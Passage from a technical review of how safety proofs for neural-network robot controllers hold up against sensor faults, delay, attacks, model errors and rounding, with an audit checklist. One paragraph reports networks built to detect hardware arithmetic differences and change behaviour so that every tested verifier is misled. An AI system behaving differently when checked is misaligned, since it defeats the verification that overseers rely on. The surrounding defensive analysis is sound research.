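On the quadrotor, the filter that requires one command to be safe for every possible state had no unsafe runs and few timeouts. Its main disadvantage was computing time, although Rober and colleagues describe such filters as too conservative. Their own filters did well, but zero unsafe runs in 1,000 is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%. The error was also constant within each run, so the test did not cover errors that change at the worst moments.

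DMR-CBF has a worst-case guarantee only when an extra check succeeds. After choosing a command, the filter checks whether the remaining margin is large enough to cover the effect that the error in G could have. The paper does not report how often the check succeeded. NMR-CBF has no formal guarantee.

They also tested NMR-CBF on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of its movement. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. With NMR-CBF, it avoided both obstacles in all ten trials, compared with seven out of ten with an ordinary barrier function. If the two methods were equally good, all three failures would occur with the ordinary one by chance about one time in ten, so the trials are modest evidence of an improvement.

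### A filter with a probabilistic bound

Suganda and Hu use conformal bounds in a filter for the robot that follows another by camera. The follower must stay between 0.3 and 3 metres from the leader and keep it within about 44 degrees of the centre of the image. At each step, the filter reduces the barrier function by a margin:

h̃(x̂) = h(x̂) − L · q(x̂)

L bounds how fast h changes with the state, and q is the conformal error bound for the current region. Near the border between two regions, q changes gradually so that the command does not change suddenly. The filter applies the ordinary barrier condition to h̃. Since the leader's motion also affects h, the leader sends its commands to the follower by radio.

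They ran 100 trials of each version on a simulated oval track:

| Error bound in the filter | Successful trials (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Depends on the region | 95 |
| One wide bound, from data near the camera's limits | 73 |
| One narrow bound, from data in the safest region | 23 |
| None | 4 |

The narrow bound failed because it underestimated errors near the edge of the image. The wide bound often left no command that satisfied the condition. A larger margin can therefore make a system less reliable if the filter has no fallback for that case.

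The guarantee is probabilistic. For a run through all three regions, it is 44% by the earlier union-bound calculation. The guarantee also assumes that the filter can always find a command.

The proof appears to need another assumption. The filter limits how fast h̃ would fall if the estimate moved as the robot's equations predict, but the estimate also moves when the perception error changes. The network outputs the leader's direction in steps of about 4.4 degrees, so near the edge of the image a single step could make h̃ negative, whatever the follower does. The conformal bound limits the size of the error but not how suddenly it changes. Dean and colleagues avoid this problem because their condition limits how fast h falls at the true state. Without a similar argument for h̃, the 44% figure is not fully proved, and the simulated trials are better evidence that the controller works.

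## Whether guarantees hold with real sensors, faults and attacks

A sensor that is usually accurate to a few centimetres can occasionally be wrong by several metres. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested how such errors affect a verified system. They proved that certain neural networks steer a small racing car safely, then used those networks to drive a real car.

### The racing car

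Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 12 neural networks to steer a car that drives at up to about 2.4 metres per second through hallways with right-angle turns. The car's only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. Each network computes a steering angle from 21 of these distances and has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

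The goal was to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn. The LiDAR model calculates every reading from the car's position and heading. For each ray, it divides the car's distance from the wall the ray hits by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall. If the wall is 1 metre away and the angle is 60 degrees, the reading is 2 metres. Readings are capped at 5 metres. The model has no error term, so the proof assumes perfect readings.

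The tool Verisig split the starting range into small pieces and proved the property for seven of the 12 networks. It ran out of time on four and crashed on one. The networks took about a tenth of the computing time. The models of the car and the LiDAR took the rest, partly because a ray from an uncertain position may hit any of several walls, and Verisig has to follow each possibility. With 41 rays, compared with 1,081 in a full scan, 2 of the 100 pieces did not finish within a day.

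Each network drove the real car ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 metres away.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five verified with the range in 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
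| Two verified only with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the LiDAR detects nothing. A wall 1.5 metres away then appears to be 5 metres away. Several such errors at a turn can make a wall look like an opening.

The proof shows that the car stays away from the walls if every reading matches the LiDAR model. A deflected ray violates that condition, so the proof does not apply to runs where one occurs, and these crashes do not contradict it.

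Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surfaces are covered. The table gives little support for this, because with covered surfaces 90% of the unverified networks' runs were safe, compared with 91% for the verified networks. The size of the pieces was more informative. A network that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to its input, and the two networks that needed them almost always crashed with the surfaces uncovered. However, both came from the same training algorithm, and all six networks from the other algorithm were safe in nine of ten uncovered runs, including the one that Verisig could not verify.

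Raising ε to 3.5 metres would not help, because the error box would include scans that show hardly any walls, and no controller could steer by them. It would be better to model the fault as a few rays reading 5 metres while the others stay accurate. If up to five of the 21 rays can fail, each scan has 27,896 possible patterns of failed rays, and the car takes ten scans a second.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the fault in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. Four networks were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten uncovered runs on the real car. The team could not train a network that tolerated the fault. Missing rays have since become a standard test for similar cars. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), for example, tests a safety monitor in simulation with three or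 five rays missing.

### Learning the faults from data

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (December 2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues used 115 recorded runs of the racing car to add these faults to the LiDAR model. The recordings did not include the car's true position, so the researchers estimated it with a filter. They then calculated what each ray should have read and labelled the ray as faulty if the recorded value differed by more than a threshold.

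They trained a classifier on these labels to predict which rays will fail at a given position and heading. The new LiDAR model sets those rays to 5 metres and leaves the others unchanged. They chose a classifier because a network with continuous outputs would have to produce every value between the correct distance and 5 metres, most of which never occur. They also trained a denoiser, a small network that restores the scan before the controller reads it.

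Verisig proved that a car with the denoiser and one of the earlier controllers takes the turn safely from anywhere in a 20-centimetre starting range. The proof required 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average, or about 2.8 years in total if run one after another.

This proof includes a fault that the 2019 proof left out, but it depends on the classifier. The version used in the proof predicted every ray correctly in 87% of the scans it was trained on. Waite and colleagues had too little data for a separate test set. The classifier also predicts only one pattern of faults for each position and heading, so if a surface deflects a ray on one pass but not on the next, the proof covers only the predicted case.

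To check the model in another way, they simulated four controllers without the denoiser and compared the results with the real runs:

| Controller | Safe on the real car (%) | Safe in simulation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 88 |
| 2 (used in the proof) | 90 | 92 |
| 3 | 90 | 98 |
| 4 | 0 | 29 |

The model correctly ranks the worst controller but probably overestimates its safety. If that controller were really safe in 29% of runs, the probability of ten crashes in ten runs would be only about 3%.

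The study includes no new runs on the car. The controller used in the proof had already been safe in nine of ten uncovered runs without the denoiser, so ten more runs could hardly show an improvement.

### Newer hardware tests

Many later hardware experiments use an external tracking system, which removes most of the measurement error. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a small car with a learned safety filter drove ten laps of an unfamiliar track at up to 1.5 metres per second without a collision. It got its position from motion-capture cameras because its own LiDAR localisation drifted badly at higher speeds. The laps therefore test the filter against delay and an imperfect motion model, but not against errors from the sensor the car would use outside the laboratory.

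*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor robot that uses its own LiDAR. Software reduces 1,080 distance readings to 11 values between 0 and 3 metres, the same format as in simulation. The robot can then reuse a verified safety layer without a new proof, as long as the values stay within the verified bounds. Values within those bounds can still be wrong, for example if a wall 1 metre away reads as 3 metres. The processing makes the robot less sensitive to isolated bad rays, but several neighbouring rays may fail together, as they did in the hallway.

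Fewer tests involve several agents. In a survey of 330 papers on swarms and multi-robot systems, Phillips and colleagues found that 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% flew more than three drones outdoors. Indoors, *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) used a learned policy to make small drones swap places across a circle with a 1-metre radius. One PC ran the policy for all the drones, so the flights did not test communication between them.

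Phillips and colleagues tested their method outdoors on eight drones, which exchanged boxes containing the positions each could reach in the next 4 seconds. Each box allowed 1.5 metres for GPS error. To force collisions, a ground station ordered all the drones to the same point. The drones detected all 140 attempted collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and braked.

This test is the strongest hardware evidence here for checking several agents with realistic sensors and radios. A conventional controller flew the drones, though, so the test does not show that a guarantee for interacting neural networks holds outdoors. The 140 attempts were also not independent, because the same command sent several drones towards a collision at once.

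### Delay and lost messages

A correct measurement becomes wrong as the agent moves. An agent travelling at 2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a neighbour that uses a position 0.2 seconds old must allow for an extra 0.4 metres of error. If the sensor itself is off by up to 0.1 metres, the total bound is 0.5 metres. In general,

total error ≤ ε + vτ

where v is the agent's maximum speed and τ is the maximum age of the data. If two agents approach each other at 2 metres per second each and both positions are 0.2 seconds old, the delay alone can change the measured distance by 0.8 metres.

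The conversion is sound if v and τ are true maxima. It is also conservative, because an old position always lags behind the agent, while the box allows equal errors ahead of it. If the agent also sends its velocity and the time of measurement, the receiver can extrapolate to reduce the error. For an agent that accelerates at no more than 3 metres per second squared and whose measured velocity is off by at most 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds then adds at most ½ × 3 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08 metres. The agents' clocks have to agree, because a difference of 0.05 seconds would add another 0.1 metres at 2 metres per second.

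Delay also makes measurements private, because a robot may know its own position immediately while its neighbour receives it 0.2 seconds later.

When messages are lost, an agent has to use older data. With a message every 0.1 seconds, each consecutive loss adds 0.2 metres of error at 2 metres per second. If messages can fail at random, there is no maximum number of consecutive losses, so no fixed ε is large enough. One solution is for the agent to brake whenever its latest data is more than 0.5 seconds old. The delay then adds at most 1 metre of error while the learned controller is in control, but the analysis has to cover braking as well.

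Phillips and colleagues found that their drones received only about 60% of the expected messages, with delays of up to 2.8 seconds. A drone at its top speed of 10 metres per second moves 28 metres in that time. To avoid this error, each drone sends a box containing its predicted positions for the next 4 seconds instead of its current position. A box that arrives 2.8 seconds late is still valid for 1.2 seconds, provided that the sender keeps to its predicted motion.

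They also calculated how often to send the boxes. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost and losses are independent, the probability that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Their formula for the longest interval between messages adds the delay to the 4 seconds before the collision and divides by 4. It should subtract the delay, which uses up part of that time. For a delay of 2.8 seconds, the printed formula gives an interval of 1.7 seconds instead of 0.3.

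The drones sent a box every 0.5 seconds, which is often enough for the average delay of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, only three boxes that show the collision could arrive before it happened, and the chance of receiving at least one falls to 94%. That estimate leaves out the time needed to brake. Losses may also come in bursts, which would lower the probability further.

The verification software can also add a delay. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, computed reachable sets every 0.2 seconds for a simulated wheeled robot and switched to another controller when a set touched an obstacle. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so if a computation takes 0.2 seconds, the robot can move up to 0.044 metres before it finishes. The computation also treated the robot's estimated position as exact. A real robot would need a starting box large enough to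 cover both this movement and the error in the position estimate.

### GPS failure and mistaken identity

A drone that loses GPS must rely on other sensors, which may be less accurate. Angadi, Budda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Leader-Follower Formation Control for Cooperative UAVs in GPS-Degraded Environments*, simulated a drone that follows a leader and switches to its camera when GPS fails. The root-mean-square position error was 0.25 metres on a straight flight and 0.45 metres with GPS disabled, and the maximum deviations were 0.60 and 0.95 metres. An error bound fitted to the straight flight would probably have been too small after GPS failed.

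A verifier can give each mode its own error bound ε, but the proof must also cover the switch between modes. In the simulation, the error rose briefly when GPS stopped and then settled at a lower level, so the transition may need the largest bound. An outage can also affect every agent in an area at once, which a proof that allows only one agent to lose GPS would not cover.

The drone takes its leader to be the object that its image network most confidently labels "drone", so it could mistake a third drone for the leader. The simulation contained only two drones, so this could not happen there. If the leader is 3 metres ahead and another drone is 8 metres ahead, confusing them causes an error of 5 metres, even if the camera measures both distances perfectly.

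Mistaken identity is easier to handle as a separate case than by using a large error bound ε. The analyst reorders the neighbours in the network's input and repeats the proof. Three neighbours can be assigned to three inputs in six ways. If the network treats all neighbours alike, swapping their complete sets of measurements doesn't change its output, but attaching one neighbour's velocity to another's position still can. Missing neighbours and false detections also need separate cases.

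### Falsified measurements

If an attacker can alter measurements, coverage figures and conformal bounds no longer apply, because the attacker chooses the errors instead of their coming from the same distribution as the test data. A worst-case proof still applies, but only if every altered reading stays within the proof's error bound ε.

The corridor robot from the discussion of pairs moves half the distance by which the measured gap exceeds 1.5 metres. With errors of up to 0.5 metres in each position, only gaps up to 1.5 metres were unsafe. If an attacker can make the robot read any gap up to 10 metres, it may move as much as 4.25 metres, so every gap up to 5.25 metres is unsafe.

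Independent sensors can restore the original bound. Suppose three sensors measure the same position, each accurate to within ε unless compromised, and an attacker controls at most one. The robot uses the median, the middle of the three readings. At least one uncompromised reading is at or below the median and at least one is at or above it, so the median is also within ε of the true position and the existing proof applies unchanged. To tolerate s compromised sensors this way, the robot needs 2s + 1 sensors. With only two, it can detect a disagreement of more than 2ε but cannot tell which sensor is wrong.

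If the sensors measure different things, the reachability analysis has to cover each combination of sensors that may be compromised. For each combination, the analyst lets the compromised sensors report any value in their range, keeps the error bound ε for the others and computes the reachable set. The system is safe if the union of these sets is safe. With six sensors, of which up to two may be compromised, there are 15 pairs to check. Computing a whole run for each pair assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. If the attacker can switch between sensors, the analyst has to take the union at every step.

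Both methods assume a limit on how many sensors fail together. Three GPS receivers that accept the same false signal provide no more protection than one. Accidental faults can also affect several sensors at once, since two LiDARs may both miss the same shiny wall. In a team, a compromised agent can send different false positions to different neighbours, so the analysis must allow private errors, which can differ from one neighbour to the next.

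### Errors in the motion model

A larger ε cannot make up for a wrong motion model, because measurement error affects the machine only through the network. If the track robot is 0.5 metres from the wall and its readings are off by up to 0.2 metres, its neuron is inactive and the model predicts that it stays where it is. On a sloping floor it could still roll towards the wall. The analysis needs a separate error w in the motion:

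x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t) + e(t)) + c + w(t)

To estimate w, an engineer records the state and the command, predicts the next state, and compares the prediction with the next recorded state. The recorded states must come from a more accurate sensor than the robot's own. If the track robot's reference positions are off by up to 0.01 metres, the comparison can be off by up to 0.02 metres.

The racing-car proof contains an example of such an error. Ivanov and colleagues set the slip angle, the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, to zero. They say it is small at low speeds and leaving it out made no significant difference to the model's predictions. But in their equations the slip angle depends on the steering angle, not on speed, and is 7.6 degrees at the maximum steering angle of 15 degrees.

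Over a right-angle turn with the same steering commands, the models with and without slip end about 0.32 metres apart, or roughly 0.22 metres in each direction. The proof is meant to guarantee a distance of 0.3 metres from the walls. A real controller would correct some of the difference as its readings changed, so the car would not necessarily come too close, but the simplification still needs an error term or a check in the closed loop.

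Hardware tests check a motion model only for the motions the vehicle performs. *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (2024) tested a planner that used a small network to model how a car drifts into a parking space. The car followed one trajectory, which the method had identified as safe, ten times. The repeated runs measure how much the motion varies along that trajectory, but the model could be less accurate for another speed or turning point.

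### The verified network and the deployed one

Verification tools usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the ReLU. With real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

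The order of operations also matters. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding them in that order can give 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Parallel processors may change the order from one run to the next. The paper also presents networks deliberately designed to detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware. These networks misled every verifier tested. Because they were designed to do so, the result matters most for networks from untrusted sources.

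For an ordinary network, the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is usually tiny compared with a sensor error of several centimetres, but it matters when a proof has almost no margin. Rounding error is more likely to matter with coarser arithmetic. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* notes that reachability analysis normally assumes real numbers and ignores the fixed-point formats common in embedded computers.

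With measurement errors of up to 0.1 metres and exact commands, the track robot never comes closer to the wall than 0.9 metres, so a proof for that distance has no margin. Suppose its computer rounds commands to the nearest 1/64 of a metre. At 0.911 metres from the wall, the robot may measure 1.011 metres, for which the exact command is −0.00825. The computer rounds this to −0.0156, and the robot stops at 0.895 metres, which is closer than the proof allows.

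An analyst can account for rounding by adding an error r to the command, so that u = π(y) + r, and bounding r for the deployed software. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) model safety as a game in which the controller chooses the actions and an opponent perturbs sensing, actuation and computation, including rounding errors. They aim for guarantees over unlimited time.

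The alternative is to verify the program code itself, but current tools are poor at this. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, an incorrect one on 3% and none on the rest, so about one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong.

### Auditing a claim about two robots

Suppose a company says that its two delivery robots cannot collide in a hall 10 metres square. Each robot is a disc of radius 0.5 metres with a top speed of 1 metre per second. A ceiling camera broadcasts both positions every 0.1 seconds, and each robot runs a copy of the same network. The proof allows an error of 0.2 metres in each coordinate and shows that the centres are at least 1.2 metres apart at every time step. An auditor would list the premises like this:

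| Premise | Measurement that tests it | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each coordinate is within 0.2 metres when the network uses it | Compare whole runs with a more accurate tracking system, in all lighting conditions, and include the age of the data | Repeat the proof with a larger ε |
| Both networks read the same values | Log and compare their inputs at every step | Repeat the proof with separate errors for each robot |
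| The camera never confuses the robots | Drive them close together and check the reported identities | Add markers, or prove safety with the positions swapped |
| The robots move as the equations predict | Compare predicted and actual moves, with full and empty loads | Add a motion error and repeat the proof |
| The robots start in allowed positions and stay in the analysed region | Log their true positions | The proof stops applying when a robot leaves |
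| The gap between time steps is too short for a collision | Measure the top speed and the longest step | Enlarge the collision set |
| The deployed network gives the verified commands | Compare the weights, then run logged inputs through both versions on the robot's computer | Add a bound on the difference, or verify the deployed version |
| Nobody falsifies the positions | No run can rule this out; inspect access to the camera and radio | Add independent sensors and a verified way to stop |

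The auditor records 59 runs, in which the camera's largest error is 0.15 metres. The positions are up to 0.1 seconds old when the networks use them, and a robot can move 0.1 metres in that time. The total error can therefore reach 0.25 metres, so the first premise in the table fails, although the camera's error alone would satisfy it.

In three of the runs, one robot also missed a message and reused the previous position. Its data was then up to 0.2 seconds old, which raised the possible error to 0.35 metres. The other robot had received the new position, so the networks also received different values.

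The speed check succeeds. The robots approach each other at no more than 2 metres per second, so their relative position changes by at most 0.2 metres per step. Between two steps, the centres can come at most 0.1 metres closer than the proven 1.2 metres, so they stay at least 1.1 metres apart, which is more than the 1 metre required for the discs.

The company could repeat the proof with separate errors of 0.35 metres for each robot. This would cover one missed message but not two in a row, which could raise the error to 0.45 metres. Alternatively, it could halve the top speed, which would limit the normal error to 0.2 metres. A missed message could still raise the error to 0.25 metres, so a robot would have to stop whenever a message failed to arrive. The slower robots would also need a new proof that covers one robot stopping while the other keeps moving.

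Even if all 59 runs had met every premise, the auditor could not have confirmed that the robots "cannot collide". If 5% of runs violated a premise, the chance of seeing no violations in 59 independent runs would be just under 5%. The company could therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the proof covers at least 95% of runs under the same conditions.
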